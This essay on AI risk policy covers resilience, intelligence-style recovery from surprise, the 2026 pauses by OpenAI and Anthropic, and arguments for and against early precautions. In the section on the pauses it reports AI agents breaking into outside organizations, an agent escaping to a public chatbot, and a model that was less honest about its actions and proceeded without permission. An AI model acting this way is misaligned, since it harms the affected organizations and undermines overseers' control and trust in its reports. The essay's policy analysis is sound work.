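Resilience means making society harder to hurt, whoever endangers it. The Carnegie Endowment points out that restricting access to key materials and DNA synthesis might prevent people from making biological weapons even if an AI gave them expert advice, and no one would need to know which model it was. OpenAI has called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modeled on cybersecurity and building codes, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*.

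Software repairs are a current example of resilience, but they must reach the people who need them. While testing its defenses in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, that could let attackers run their own code. Brotli then released a repaired version, which protects its users from human criminals as well as AI agents. The programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but nobody released the correction for months.

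### Preparing to recover

Bar starts from the orthodox premise that governments can't fully avoid strategic surprise and asks how they can recover from it. He uses the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's 1983 distinction between situational surprise, which comes from a known threat that seemed unlikely at the time, and fundamental surprise, which comes from a scenario that nobody had seriously considered.

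According to Bar, Israel recovered quickly from the October 7 attack because it already knew a great deal about Hamas and its ally Hezbollah. The following year, it struck thousands of Hezbollah members through their pagers. It knew much less about the Houthis in Yemen and took longer to respond to them. After September 11, the United States likewise lacked people who knew the languages and religious politics of its new enemies. Bar thinks extra money after an attack can only marginally shorten the delay, since expertise takes years to build.

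Bar therefore recommends "contingency intelligence", in which agencies list unlikely but dangerous scenarios, watch for signs of them and build some basic expertise in advance. The advice is good, and the American recovery after Pearl Harbor suggests that a little expertise can be enough. American codebreakers had only one Japanese linguist until 1937 and still had few in 1941, but six months after the attack they knew Japan's plan for Midway. Bar's categories are hard to apply, though. He says September 11 may count as a fundamental surprise because American agencies had not been told to look for hijacked planes used as weapons, but some American analysts had raised the possibility, and he notes that Israel had rehearsed for it.

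Bar does not discuss AI accidents, but his argument applies to them too. Before an attack, a company or government can keep a team that understands agents' records, store those records where no agent can alter them, and maintain a list of whom to call. It can't recruit that team once an attack is under way. OpenAI's guidelines call for such tamper-proof storage. By late October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which gives some idea of how much work recovery involves.

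### Did the pauses of 2026 come before harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. The table lists what had happened before each pause.

| Month | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: employees' access to a model built for long tasks | Misbehavior that its tests had not covered |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
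| August | Anthropic: some risky training environments and outside cyber tests | Break-ins by its models at three organizations |
| September | OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models, for 11 days | An agent's escape to a public chatbot |
| September | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |

Only the last case clearly shows a company acting on a warning before anything went wrong outside a test. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after testers found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. The decision was fairly easy. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described holding back the new model as part of the normal course of business.

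The August pause at OpenAI is a mixed case because the company cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The July pause shows the weakness of tests most directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company's existing evaluations missed the failures, which employees noticed while using the model. The company then used what it had learned to build new tests.

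On the whole, action followed trouble, as the orthodox school would expect. A reformist can answer that the trouble was small compared with what the companies fear, and that each incident led to better safeguards before a worse one occurred. Learning this way is reasonable if dangers grow gradually, but it would fail if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

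Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company gave competition as its reason, since a developer that stops while close rivals continue may lose its position without making anyone safer. The Carnegie Endowment had already suggested in 2024 that voluntary promises include an "escape clause" for cases where a less careful rival was about to build a better model. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a later essay, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's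 chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the related argument that a successful company can spread good practices by example, through competition for recruits and customers. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company does this only some of the time, and that it could set an example from second place.

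The episode only partly fits Betts's idea of the atrophy of reform. Anthropic adopted its pledge before any disaster and dropped it as the danger was growing, so fading memory can't explain the change. But a pledge to stop work became a greater disadvantage as the race grew closer, and Betts did not expect people to keep up reforms that brought them no benefit. This kind of self-interest is closer to Zegart's account.

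Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, after seeing its own models break into other people's systems. It did not need a written pledge to pause at that point. It is much less certain that the company would have paused because of a test result alone, with a rival close behind.

A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the competitive problem. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on capability. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal did not specify the first threshold or how to pass it. It would make if-then commitments harder to abandon, but developers would still have to detect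 when they had reached a threshold.

### The case for waiting

Standing precautions cost money every year, including years in which nothing happens. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, and says its new security measures have caused "great cost and delays" to research. If the yearly risk in the earlier example were 0.2% instead of 2%, unprotected losses would average only 2 a year, and no precaution costing more than 1.6 would be worth buying.

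A precaution may also address the wrong danger. Cutting a model off from the internet during training does not stop a customer from misusing it after release. If the precaution in the example had only an even chance of guarding against the right threat, the average loss would be 12 a year instead of 4, and even the weaker warning system would be a better choice.

Heavy requirements can also protect large companies from competitors. Anthropic's researchers wrote that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can more easily employ people to write and review such documents than a new company can, and it may welcome a rule that its rivals can't afford to follow.

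The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may get it only from a disaster. More research will not quickly remove the problem, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus.

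Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known argument for waiting when he compared worries about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* answers that a single breakthrough could bring very powerful AI within months, so governments need rules ready before then. The comparison also fits less well now that AI agents have broken into real companies. But those incidents are evidence for precautions against break-ins, and a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

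The best reply to the evidence dilemma is to begin with reversible precautions that would help against many dangers. The Carnegie Endowment argues that strong protection for model weights helps whether the danger is a weapon, a cyberattack or something nobody has imagined. Repaired software is also valuable even if AI progress stops. Expensive measures against a single danger, such as long pauses, need better evidence. A law could limit the advantage it gives incumbents by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models, and it could set a date for reviewing each requirement. Betts would warn that the review may come in a quiet year, when people can easily doubt the danger but the expense is obvious.
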